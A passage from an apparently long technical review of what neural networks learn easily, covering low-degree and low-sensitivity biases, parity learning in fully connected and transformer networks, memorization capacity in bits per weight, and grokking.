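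Changing the network can weaken its preference for low degrees, but the eigenvalues still add up to the same total. Yang and Salman give the example of a 32-layer network with S-shaped hidden units and large starting weights, where only the last layer trains. On 7 bits, its kernel gives every odd-degree parity the same eigenvalue and every even-degree parity zero, so the network has no preference for low degrees among odd functions. But if the same held for 100 bits, each odd parity would have an eigenvalue of 2⁻⁹⁹, and the network would learn a single bit as slowly as a parity over 99 bits. For ordinary networks, they found more moderate effects. Greater depth helps with higher degrees, but only up to an optimal depth, which they confirmed by training networks on polynomials of 128 bits.

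### How many examples each degree needs

So far we have assumed unlimited examples. With m examples, kernel regression always predicts with a weighted sum of the m functions K(x, x₁), …, K(x, xₘ), one for each training input. The labels affect only the weights in this sum. However, there are C(n, k) parities of degree k, all perpendicular to each other, and m functions can't cover more than m perpendicular directions. Since the kernel and the random inputs treat all positions alike, no parity of a given degree has an advantage over the others. The expected squared error on any k-sparse parity is therefore at least

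1 − m / C(n, k),

where 1 is the error from always answering 0. For a 10-sparse parity on 100 bits and 100,000 examples, the sample that Singhal and colleagues gave their transformer, the error would stay within 6 × 10⁻⁹ of 1. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) also finds that kernel regression needs on the order of nᵏ examples for a k-sparse parity.

Ghorbani and colleagues prove a similar result for all target functions, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in n dimensions. If the number of examples is between nˡ and nˡ⁺¹, and not too close to either end, these kernel methods can fit at most a polynomial of degree l. At n = 100, between about 10,000 and a million examples are enough for degree 2 but not for degree 3. The result covers fully connected networks of any depth, if they are wide enough for the kernel to stay fixed.

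They also tested this with a cubic target, the sum of xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ over 30 or 50 inputs. The linear approximation of a two-layer network did no better than a constant guess. The full network did much better when they chose the first-layer weights using knowledge of the target and fitted only the output weights. So the network can approximate the target well, but fixed-kernel training doesn't find that approximation.

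### When the data never cover part of the input space

Sometimes no number of examples can determine the target. Suppose that the target is x₁x₂ but every training input has x₁ = 1. On these inputs x₁x₂ equals x₂, so both functions fit perfectly, and so does any mixture

(1 − α)x₂ + αx₁x₂.

On the unseen inputs, where x₁ = −1, the correct answer is −x₂ and the mixture gives (1 − 2α)x₂. A network with α below ½ therefore gets every unseen input wrong.

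The kernel determines α. Averaging over the seen half is the same as averaging over all inputs with a weight of 1 + x₁, which is 2 on the seen half and 0 on the other. If the network starts out answering 0, its error on the seen half is proportional to x₂, and x₂(1 + x₁) = x₂ + x₁x₂. The kernel multiplies the first term by λ₁ and the second by λ₂, so each step adds a multiple of λ₁x₂ + λ₂x₁x₂ to the output. Training ends with

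α = λ₂ / (λ₁ + λ₂).

Since λ₂ is smaller than λ₁ by a factor of order n, α is of order 1/n. With 100 bits, the network learns almost exactly x₂.

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues generalize this example using the min-degree interpolator. This is the function that fits the training data with the smallest sum of squared Fourier coefficients at the highest degree, with ties broken by the sum at the next highest degree, and so on. They prove that a random features model, a network that trains only its output layer, learns this function up to an error that vanishes as n grows, provided that the target depends on a fixed number of bits and the hidden units meet a technical condition. They also prove results for some linear networks in which every weight is trained, but a linear function has degree at most 1, so the only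 replacement such a network can make is a constant for a frozen bit.

In their experiments with 15 bits, a transformer that reads all positions at once behaved much like the random features model. One target was x₁x₂, and the training data left out the inputs where both bits are −1. The min-degree interpolator is then x₁ + x₂ − 1, which both models learned almost exactly. On the missing inputs it gives −3 instead of +1. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on two-bit parity in *Making Transformers Logical*. Their standard transformer had 100% accuracy on the seen inputs and 0% on the unseen ones in all five runs.

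This preference also helps explain why networks trained on short inputs often fail on longer ones. If we treat +1 as a blank, a string's length is its number of −1s. Abbe and colleagues prove that on strings of length at most r, some function of degree at most r agrees with the full parity. When they trained a network with four hidden layers on the parity of 15 bits, shorter training strings led it to put less weight on the full parity and more on low-degree terms.

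### Where the lowest-degree rule fails

The result for the example with x₁ frozen at 1 depends on the network. Abbe and colleagues tested 16-bit inputs on a transformer with causal attention, which lets each position use only earlier positions, as in most language models. They also removed the network's information about the order of the positions. α averaged 0.55 when the two relevant bits came first and the first bit was frozen, and 0.47 when they came last and the last bit was frozen. It was at most 0.15 in the six other arrangements they tried. Restoring the position information reduced the largest value to 0.17, and with attention in both directions α was negligible in every arrangement.

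The number of irrelevant bits also affects which function a network learns. With a 4-bit parity, one bit frozen and no other inputs, their transformer almost recovered the true parity. With more irrelevant bits, it quickly switched to the 3-bit parity of the remaining bits. Fully connected networks with four hidden layers, and two-layer networks scaled so that their hidden units change substantially, learned mixtures that kept a noticeable part of the higher-degree function. Large step sizes could increase that part.

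The random features theorem itself depends on the hidden units. If they square their weighted sums, degree 1 has no priority over degree 2, and with ordinary units the preference exists but is weaker. It can also fail when inputs take more than two values. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, consider a target that always equals 1, with x₁ = 1 throughout training and at least three possible values for every other input. The lowest-degree fit is the constant 1. But for large n, a random features model whose units compute (1 + z)² learns

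(2/5)x₁ + 3/5,

which also equals 1 whenever x₁ = 1. In their experiments with transformers, some runs gave the lowest-degree fit and others a higher-degree one.

A network's design can also override the preference. Ma and colleagues added a trainable mask to the transformer's attention that initially favored connections between the relevant positions. Accuracy on the unseen inputs of two-bit parity rose from 0% to 100%. When they put the same pattern into the starting weights instead, accuracy stayed at 0% because training erased the pattern. The function was the same in all of these runs, so its description length can't explain the difference.

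### Degree compared with description length

For sparse parities, the two orderings agree. Specifying one of the C(n, k) subsets takes log₂ C(n, k) bits, so the bound on the eigenvalue is

λₖ ≤ 2^(−number of bits needed to specify the subset).

For a 10-sparse parity on 100 bits, that is 2⁻⁴⁴. A learner that halved a program's weight for each additional bit of length would rank parities in the same order, at least those over up to half of the positions. The orderings agree even though the kernel doesn't measure program length, because when many parities have the same degree, each needs a long description to single it out and each gets a small part of the kernel's total.

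For other functions the orderings can differ enormously. The bit counts below again leave out the fixed code:

| Function of 100 bits | Bits to specify | Degree | Eigenvalue for a typical wide network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen bit | about 7 | 1 | of order 1/100 |
| Weighted sum with arbitrary 32-bit weights | about 3,200 | 1 | of order 1/100 |
| Parity of the first 10 bits | a few | 10 | at most 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
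| Parity of 10 random bits | about 44 | 10 | at most 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Parity of all 100 bits | about 7 | 100 | at most 2 × 10⁻³⁰ |

A wide network learns the weighted sum at the same rate as a single bit, even though the sum has by far the longest description, and it would practically never learn the full parity, which has one of the shortest. Abbe and colleagues describe the preference for low degree as a form of Occam's razor, but they think one based on description length would often suit reasoning tasks better.

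### Networks whose features change

The results on exponential decay, eigenvalues and the need for nᵏ examples all assume a fixed kernel, but the experiments on sine waves and transformers and the theorems on linear networks don't. In most networks used in practice, the hidden units change during training, which researchers call feature learning. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) studies infinitely wide networks with a different scaling that lets their hidden units change too. Such networks can learn polynomials that depend on only a few inputs from far less data than fixed-kernel networks need.

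Feature learning makes high-degree functions easier to learn, but they remain harder than low-degree ones. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) finds that when networks learn sparse parities by noisy gradient descent, error drops sharply once there are enough examples. With a moderate amount of noise, the drop takes fewer examples. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* mentions a conjecture that the fewest examples a network needs to learn a k-sparse parity is of order n^(k/2), or n if that is larger. This is far below nᵏ, but it still grows rapidly with k. Generative models show the same pattern. In *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026), they had to learn that the bits in each group satisfy a parity rule. They learned the rule early for small groups and much later, or never, for large ones. More layers helped, although one layer is enough to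 express the rule.

On real data, degree is only part of what determines the order. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, approximate the kernel's eigenvalues for images. Let γᵢ be the variance of the data along its i-th principal direction (the first is the direction in which the data vary most, and so on). A polynomial with degree aᵢ in direction i then has an eigenvalue of about

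c × γ₁^a₁ × γ₂^a₂ × …,

where c depends on the total degree and the network. On uniform bits all directions have the same variance, so only the total degree matters. In images the variances differ greatly. If c were the same for both degrees, a quadratic function along a direction with variance 0.5 would have an eigenvalue of 0.25c, and a linear function along a direction with variance 0.01 would have only 0.01c. The network would then learn the quadratic function first. Karkada and colleagues trained fully connected networks with feature learning on CIFAR-5m, a large set of small synthetic images, and these learned the polynomials in the order that the formula predicts.

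What counts as "low frequency" therefore depends on the data and how the network receives them. In an example from *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026), the first layer turns a single number into waves whose frequencies center on some value μ instead of on zero. The network then learns frequencies near μ before lower ones. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (2026) likewise argues that simplicity is best measured relative to the data. The optimizer also affects what the network learns first. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) finds that Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of its updates across directions, learns different components of the data at more similar rates than two simpler methods do, which offsets some of the bias.

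Depth can also change which functions count as low-degree. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio et al., 2026) analyzes a simplified form of training in which layers learn one after another from very small starting weights. Each layer receives features z₁, z₂, … from the layer below and uses the averages of y·zᵢ and y·zᵢ·zⱼ to find combinations of them that correlate with the label y. The next layer does the same with the new features. When data were scarce, this procedure distinguished animals from vehicles in small photographs at least as well as the early stages of layer-by-layer gradient descent.

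To see how this helps, take the target

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄.

The averages of y·x₁·x₂ and y·x₃·x₄ are both 1, so the first layer can find both pairs. If the next layer receives a = x₁x₂ and b = x₃x₄ as features, the target becomes a + b + ab. The last term has degree 4 in the original input but only degree 2 in the new features. Staircase functions, which add relevant bits a few at a time, are easier to learn for a similar reason.

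A parity over three or more bits has no such first step. It is uncorrelated with every smaller parity, so the averages the first layer uses are all zero, apart from chance variation in the sample.

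## Do transformers share this preference?

Most of the theory in the previous section is about fully connected networks. In a transformer, each position instead collects information from the others through attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the input. Researchers usually describe a transformer's preferences in terms of sensitivity, which is the number of input bits that would each change the output if flipped, averaged over all inputs.

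Flipping any bit changes the parity of n bits, so the full parity has sensitivity n, the maximum. A function that returns its first bit has sensitivity 1, and a k-sparse parity has sensitivity k. For the majority of 101 bits, a flip can change the result only when the vote is 51 to 50. About 16% of inputs are that close, and flipping any of the 51 bits in the majority changes the result, so the sensitivity is about 8. In general, the majority of n bits has a sensitivity of about 0.8√n.

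Sensitivity is also the sum, over all parities in the Fourier expansion, of the squared weight times the number of bits in the parity. For the majority of three bits, that is 3 × ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 3 = 1.5. A preference for low sensitivity is therefore close to a preference for low degree, but a high-degree function can still have relatively low sensitivity if most of its weight is on small parities. The majority of 101 bits, which has degree 101, is an example.

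### Why parity is fragile in a transformer

Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that, under two simplified models of attention, no transformer computes parity at every input length. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) describes why this happens with ordinary attention. If the attention scores are bounded, each of n positions gets a share of attention of order 1/n, so flipping one bit changes the output at other positions by only order 1/n. This can't be the full explanation, because the same argument would rule out returning the first bit, which transformers learn easily.

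In 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak built a two-layer transformer that computes parity. It relies on layer normalization, a standard step that divides a position's values by their standard deviation, which greatly magnifies small differences when the deviation is close to zero. Gradient descent did not find such a solution in their experiments. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) prove that one layer is never enough, because a one-layer transformer's sensitivity grows hardly faster than √n. They also show that four layers are enough with ordinary attention and no layer normalization. Deeper transformers can therefore express parity, so something else must stop them from learning it.

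Hahn and Rofin studied how precisely the weights must be set. Let M be the product, over all layers, of the largest magnification that layer normalization produces. Their first main result is

C × (average of M²) ≥ sensitivity / √(n log n) − H/n,

where H is the number of attention heads (separate averages per layer) and C is a number that increases with the size of the weights. For parity, the right side grows like √(n / log n), so longer strings require larger weights or more magnification. For majority and the first bit, it doesn't grow.

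Strong magnification makes a network fragile. It requires standard deviations very close to zero, and a small random change to the weights usually moves them away from zero. Suppose that a transformer answers +1 or −1 and that its width is more than 12 times its number of layers. If we shift its weights a small distance in a random direction, then on long enough inputs

average squared change in the output ≥ sensitivity / n − (number of layers) × e^(−c × width)

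for some constant c > 0. For parity the first term is 1, which is also the squared error from always answering 0. Even a tiny shift therefore ruins the function on long enough strings. For majority the first term shrinks toward zero, so the theorem puts no limit on how robust the network can be.

Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, ten times for each function and length, and kept the runs that succeeded. They then added small random noise to the weights. The noise did steadily more damage to transformers trained on parity as the strings got longer. The damage was orders of magnitude smaller for transformers trained on majority, the first bit or the average of the bits, and it hardly increased with length. In 39 successful runs on the parity of 25 bits, sensitivity to this noise jumped when the loss fell to zero.

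So training at least sometimes finds the narrow region at 25 bits. The theorem describes the landscape around a solution and doesn't prove that gradient descent misses the solution. It also doesn't cover the four-layer construction of Kozachinskiy and colleagues, which has no layer normalization and encodes positions as numbers that grow with length.

### Longer strings and larger networks

Fragility helps explain why transformers that learn parity on short strings fail on longer ones. A trained network's weights are never exactly right, and an error too small to matter at length 20 may cause wrong answers at length 200. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) tested variants of majority and parity on strings longer than those in training. Accuracy stayed above 96% on the majority variants, but the transformers failed to generalize to longer strings on the parity variants.

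Transformers can fail to generalize even a one-step lookup to longer inputs. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on strings of up to 51 bits and tested them at ten times that length. Accuracy was 100% for returning the first bit and 83% for majority, but only 60% for returning the bit at a position k given in the input (`x[k]` in Python). This lookup requires attention to peak exactly at k for every possible k, and small errors in the weights have effects that grow with k and k². When Zhu and Chiang changed the model so that the k² effect no longer grew with length, accuracy rose to 85%.

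Results about extremely long strings are a poor guide to what transformers learn at practical lengths. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer with random weights almost never computes parity once strings are long enough. The same theorem applies to the function that returns the first bit. But when the researchers trained transformers on strings of 100 bits, every one trained on the first bit or majority learned it perfectly, while those trained on parity failed.

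There is little reason to expect larger transformers to do better. Extra width only strengthens the bound in Hahn and Rofin's second inequality, because it shrinks the subtracted term. Extra layers help with expressibility only up to a depth that most transformers already far exceed. Singhal and colleagues' networks with up to 1.7 billion weights also failed to learn the full parity, though they were trained on only 200 examples.

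### Recurrent networks learn different rules

Hahn and Rofin speculate that the problem affects any network that processes all positions in parallel through a fixed number of layers. A recurrent network instead reads a string one symbol at a time and updates its memory by the same rule each time. To compute parity, it needs to remember only one bit, which it flips whenever it reads a 1.

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*. For the two parities below, they trained on 30,000 strings and tuned both kinds of network extensively. For the other two rules, some of the training labels were wrong.

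| Rule | Bits to specify | Sensitivity | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | about 5 | 40 | Fails | Learns it easily |
| Parity of 4 of 40 bits | about 16 | 4 | Learns it | Near 50% on new strings |
| Majority of 5 bits out of 50 to 200 | 21 to 31 | 1.9 | Near-perfect | Below 75% on longer strings |
| One bit out of 100 to 700 | 7 to 9 | 1 | Near-perfect | Below 75% on longer strings |

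Even when the LSTMs failed, they fit all of their training labels. The transformers learned the 4-sparse parity perfectly even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. With no wrong labels, 2,500 examples could be enough for the transformers to learn it, but with 1,000 they only memorized the training examples.

Sensitivity fits the transformer's results in this table. For the LSTM, a better guide may be how many states a machine needs to compute the function while reading the string once from left to right. The full parity needs two states. A sparse parity on 40 bits needs up to about 80, because the machine also has to keep track of its position. Picking out one bit far into a long string requires the same kind of counting. However, LSTMs still failed on the sparse parity when Bhattamishra and colleagues gave them each bit's position, so counting can't be the whole explanation.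 Bhattamishra and colleagues also caution that a preference for low sensitivity doesn't directly explain why transformers learn sparse parities.

The contrast depends on the size and form of the problem. At 20 bits, both kinds of network learned both parities. At 100 bits, the transformers also failed on parities over five positions, as expected given how quickly the number of candidate subsets grows. When the strings varied in length, the two kinds of network performed similarly on variants of the sparse tasks.

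Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Both fitted every label and learned increasingly sensitive functions during training, but the transformers' final functions were much less sensitive than the LSTMs'. Part of this difference exists before training. With weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, untrained transformers were far less sensitive than untrained LSTMs. The gap was smaller with standard initializations, which gave both networks low sensitivity.

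Low sensitivity can also be a disadvantage. According to *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), it makes some functions harder for transformers to learn when the noise is in the input bits instead of the labels. LSTMs generally failed in that setting too.

### Images and text

*Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu et al., 2025) measures sensitivity on images and text, which have no bits to flip. It adds a little noise to one patch of an image, or to the numbers representing one piece of a word, checks whether the network's answer changes, and averages the results over every patch or word piece. By this measure, transformers were less sensitive than fully connected and convolutional networks on images, and than LSTMs on text. The LSTMs reacted most to recent words, while the transformers reacted about equally to all of them.

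A network might have low sensitivity simply because it relies on few inputs. To separate the two, Vasudeva and colleagues trained a single attention layer on sequences with two cues that both predicted the label. One was a marker symbol, and the other was a majority vote among more common symbols. They measured sensitivity here by replacing one symbol at random:

| Sequence | Sensitivity if the network uses the marker | Sensitivity if it uses the vote | What the network used |
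|---|---|---|---|
| Three markers, vote of 3 to 2 | 0 | 0.29 | The marker |
| One marker, vote of 12 to 5 | 0.03 | 0 | The vote |

The network used the less sensitive cue both times, even when that meant relying on more symbols. This is good evidence for a small model, but the evidence on real text is mixed. Bhattamishra and colleagues did not find that transformers were consistently less sensitive than LSTMs on two sets of movie reviews. The two groups measured sensitivity differently, which may explain the disagreement.

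### Activation functions and the size of the weights

The preference for simple functions comes partly from network components that a designer can replace. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) gave fully connected networks random weights and computed their outputs on a grid of inputs. They measured the complexity of these outputs by their average frequency, the order of the polynomials needed to describe them, and how much a standard compression method shrank them. The three measures agreed closely.

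With ordinary hidden units, the functions were simple at every depth and weight scale tested. With units that compute a sine, a bell curve or an S-shaped curve, complexity rose sharply with more layers or larger weights. Width made no difference. Transformers contain both layer normalization, which removed the effect of weight size, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and kept complexity low for all of these units.

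The same choices affected what networks learned. Teney and colleagues trained networks to classify lists of whole numbers by their sum modulo 10, 7 or 4, where a smaller modulus makes the label change more often. Networks with ordinary units could fit the training data for all three moduli but classified new lists correctly only for modulus 10. Tuning a multiplier on the units' inputs let some networks with other units solve all three, and the best multiplier was larger for smaller moduli. Other types of unit failed even with tuning, so having the right overall complexity isn't enough to learn the task.

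A second experiment used pictures in which both a handwritten digit and a colored band indicated the answer. Networks with a small multiplier relied on the color, the simpler cue, and networks with a moderate one learned more from the digit.

Teney and colleagues removed the preference altogether by building a network that gives every frequency equal weight. They found it practically useless because it had no basis for choosing among the functions that fit the data. Units suited to high frequencies don't remove the need to search either, as Barzilai and Shamir's theorem showed for sine units.

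These choices affect untrained transformers in a similar way. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences from versions of GPT-2, an early language model, using new random weights for each sequence. The sequences were fairly compressible, but less so with S-shaped or sine units and more so with the ordinary units from earlier sections.

### Short programs that suit each architecture

The largest gain in length came from a network that repeats one local step. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) trained it on parity with 16-bit strings, and it made no errors on strings of up to a million bits. However, the network had to output the running parity at every position. Each output combines the previous one with a single new bit, which makes the rule much easier to find than from the final answer alone.

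Recurrent networks are suited to short programs that carry a small memory through the string, such as the parity of the whole string. Transformers are suited to programs that average over many positions, such as majority, or that depend on only a few, such as a parity of four bits. Ordinary fully connected networks are suited to functions that change slowly with their inputs, while units with periodic activations can make sums in modular arithmetic easier to learn. None of these networks is suited to parities over many randomly chosen positions or to pseudorandom functions.

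## Which functions with long descriptions are easy to learn?

Neural networks learn many functions that no short program can compute, even though they fail to learn many one-line rules. Sometimes the network only memorizes the answers in its training data, but in other cases it also gets new inputs right.

### Storing random labels

Zhang and colleagues had a network memorize random labels for the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. Each label was chosen at random from ten classes and takes about 3.3 bits to record, so the whole set takes about 166,000 bits and has no pattern. Random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor, and the same step sizes worked. The network got 9.8% of the labels right on new photographs, where guessing averages 10%, compared with 86% when it was trained on the true labels with the same settings. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs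 in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95% of random labels, or about 12 million bits.

Networks treat real data differently from a list of arbitrary facts, though. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as it fitted the random ones. So the network learned patterns that many images share before it learned the exceptions. Adding examples also slowed training much more when some of the images were noise, because a new real photograph partly repeats what the others show.

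### How many bits a network can store

Researchers measure a network's capacity by training it on data with a known number of arbitrary bits and counting how many it retains. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random sequences of 64 symbols from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each symbol takes 11 bits, so a sequence takes 704. A memorized sequence takes fewer bits when encoded using the trained network's probabilities, and the difference is the amount the network has stored. They added up these differences over all training sequences and enlarged the dataset until the total stopped growing.

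The total stored by a network with 6.86 million weights leveled off at about 25 million bits. Across network sizes, the average was 3.5 bits per weight at 16-bit precision and 3.8 at 32-bit precision, so doubling the precision added only about 0.3 bits of storage per weight.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information language models can store. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, university, employer and other details (about 48 bits per person, not counting the name), and trained models on their biographies. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per weight, and those that saw it 100 times stored about 1 bit. Rounding the weights to 8 bits after training lost almost nothing, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per weight. The models could answer questions about the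 people, so they hadn't merely memorized the wording. In effect, they had learned a function that maps names to facts, and the shortest program for that function is a long table.

More recent estimates vary with the task. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) finds that adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a finished language model, store at least 2 bits per weight. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, get about 0.8 bits per weight for small transformers that learn random labels for pairs of numbers. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) instead measures how wide a transformer must be to memorize N items perfectly, and finds that the width grows only with the logarithm of N over the range tested. If the items are arbitrary, that trend can't continue indefinitely, because a network can't store more bits than its weights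 contain.

### Threshold functions

A stored table is useless on new inputs. The weighted vote from the first section also has a long description, and there the network does generalize. Mathematicians call it a threshold function:

h(x) = +1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > 0, and −1 otherwise.

Yuri Zuev proved in 1989 that there are about 2^(n²) threshold functions on n bits when n is large, so a typical one takes roughly n² bits to describe, or 10,000 bits at n = 100. Only a small minority of them can be written with 32-bit weights.

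Nearly all of those bits are needed only for inputs where the vote is almost tied. With 2¹⁰⁰ inputs, some weighted sums are so close to zero that changing a weight in about its hundredth binary digit flips the output, so describing the function exactly takes nearly 100 bits per weight. But near-ties are rare, so a learner can reach 99% accuracy with only five or six bits per weight, or 500 to 600 in all.

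We can calculate how well a single step of gradient descent does. Draw the target's weights from a bell curve and scale them so that their squares add up to 1. A single unit that starts with all its weights at zero then moves, up to scale, to

vᵢ = average over the examples of h(x)·xᵢ.

With unlimited data, vᵢ would be about 0.8wᵢ. With m examples, each vᵢ has a sampling error of about 1/√m, so all n errors together have length √(n/m). The angle θ between v and the true weights therefore satisfies

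tan θ ≈ √(n/m) / 0.8,

and the unit gets a fraction θ/π of new inputs wrong. For n = 100 and m = 10,000, that is about 4%. Only the ratio n/m appears in the formula, so the number of examples needed for a given accuracy is proportional to n, although the description grows like n². Training until the unit fits every example does better still, with an error of order n/m instead of its square root.

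For the full parity, the same average is zero for every bit, so this step would change the weights only through sampling error.

The unit also cannot succeed by storing the answers. Morris and colleagues cite work going back to Thomas Cover in 1965, which found that a single unit stores at most 2 bits per weight. A unit with 100 weights can therefore fit about 200 random binary labels. If it fits 10,000 labels, they almost certainly follow a rule close to the one it has learned. A larger network has enough weights to store the answers as well, but about 64% of this function's squared Fourier weight is on single bits, which such networks learn first.

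### Random polynomials of low degree

For another case, give every pair of the 100 bits a random sign cᵢⱼ and add up the products:

p(x) = sum over all pairs i < j of cᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ.

There are 4,950 pairs, so p takes 4,950 bits to describe. Linear regression on the products can find all the signs from about 4,950 examples. A very wide ordinary network receives only the raw bits, but by Ghorbani and colleagues' result it can still learn a degree-2 function from somewhere between 10,000 and a million examples.

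The degree-3 version has 161,700 terms and as many random signs, almost as much arbitrary information as the random labels on CIFAR-10. Compare it with the single term x₅x₁₇x₈₀, which takes about 17 bits to pick out. A very wide network whose kernel stays fixed learns all parities of degree 3 at the same rate, so it learns the sum of 161,700 terms exactly as fast as the single term. (Networks whose hidden units change during training can learn the single term from less data.)

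| Function of 100 bits | Bits to specify | Training from ordinary random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all bits | about 7 | No feasible number of steps is enough |
| Parity of 10 random bits | about 44 | A transformer stays near 50% after 100,000 examples |
| Sum of all pairs with random signs | 4,950 | A wide network needs 10,000 to a million examples |
| Typical threshold function | about 10,000 | One step on 10,000 examples gives about 96% |

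### Do random labels count against a preference for short programs?

Someone who thinks that training favors short programs can reply that learning random labels isn't evidence against this view. By the counting argument from the first section, hardly any list of random labels has a program much shorter than the list, so even a learner that always chose the shortest program fitting its data would have to store the list.

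This reply is correct and also applies to threshold functions. These functions, on 100 bits, can produce only about 2⁸⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible labelings of 10,000 examples. So about 800 bits are enough to specify the labels once the inputs are known, and the shortest-program learner would find a good approximation of the vote. These cases show that a long description doesn't prevent learning. To show that a network learns a longer program when a shorter one is available, we need data that both a short rule and a table fit.

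Parity data meet this condition. In Singhal and colleagues' largest run, a table of the training labels takes about 100,000 bits. The rule takes about 210 bits: 24 characters of Python at 7 bits each, plus 44 bits for the ten positions. Yet the transformer in effect learned the table. It had ample storage, since even at 1 bit per weight, its 75 million weights could have held 750 such tables.

### Grokking: from the table to the rule

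Some networks memorize their training answers first and learn the rule later, if training continues long enough. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on half of all equations a / b = c modulo 97, with each number as an unrelated symbol. The line of Python `a * pow(b, -1, 97) % 97` computes the answer, while a table of the training answers takes about 31,000 bits. The network fitted its training equations in under 1,000 steps, but it showed very little sign of generalizing until 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach nearly perfect accuracy on the other half.

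Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes after the change. Theirs was a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of all pairs. It turns each number into an angle, so that adding numbers becomes adding rotations, and gives each candidate answer c a score built from terms of the form

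cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113).

Every term equals 1 when c is the right answer. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One value wouldn't separate the answers well. With k = 14 alone, the right answer scores 1 and an answer off by 8 scores 0.998. With all five weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores about 1.4.

The network also learned the rule more gradually than its test accuracy suggests. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the network first memorized its examples, then built up the rotations while test accuracy was still poor, and finally lost what it had memorized. Test accuracy jumped during this last stage, after about 10,000 passes through the data. Networks trained on Barak and colleagues' sparse parities also made steady progress while their error stayed flat.

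### Why the rule wins

Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and found no grokking without some pressure of this kind. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses this pressure to explain grokking. A network can fit the training data with a table, with the rule, or with a mixture, and weight decay favors whichever gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. The table needs larger weights for every additional example but the rule doesn't, so weight decay favors the rule above some critical number of examples. If the network also learns the rule more slowly than the table, grokking results.

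This is a preference for small weights, though it resembles a preference for short programs because a table's description also grows with the data and a rule's doesn't. Varma and colleagues tested a case where the two preferences predict different results. They continued training a network that had already grokked, but on fewer examples than the critical number. The rule still fitted all the remaining examples, yet the network went back to a table and its test accuracy collapsed. Near the critical number, some networks settled on a mixture of the table and the rule, in one case with 83% test accuracy.

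A learner that preferred the shortest description would switch from a table to the program much earlier. The program `(a+b)%113` has nine characters, or 63 bits, and each answer in a table takes 6.8 bits, so the program is shorter once there are ten examples. In one of Power and colleagues' tasks, composing permutations of five objects, thousands of training equations were barely enough. When the training set held 25% to 30% of the data, or about 3,600 to 4,300 equations, removing another 1% of the data raised the time to generalize by 40% to 50%.

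Renaming the symbols can also make a function's description longer without making the function harder to learn. If we shuffle the names of the 97 numbers at random, a program for the new table has to include the shuffle, which adds about 505 bits. The network starts with random weights for every symbol, so on average it learns the shuffled version exactly as fast. Power and colleagues similarly point out that, for the network, addition modulo 96 and multiplication of nonzero numbers modulo 97 differ only in the names of the symbols.

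Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, since Power and colleagues' run on division used none, although adding it did more than halve the data needed compared with most other changes they tried. There are also proposed explanations other than the size of the weights. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) reports that settings of the weights that generalize fill a much larger region than settings that memorize, so a network that keeps wandering among good solutions would tend to end up in the larger region. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports a delayed, sudden drop in test error in a linear network that can't memorize its sample, and suggests that researchers may be using the word "grokking" for several different processes.

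### When the switch happens

The table doesn't always come first. Song and Ye trained transformers of many sizes on modular division and measured how long each took to generalize. They also measured how long the same network took to fit random labels with the same number of bits. The second time depended mainly on f, the number of bits divided by the network's capacity:

passes through the data ≈ 12 × e^(11.1f).

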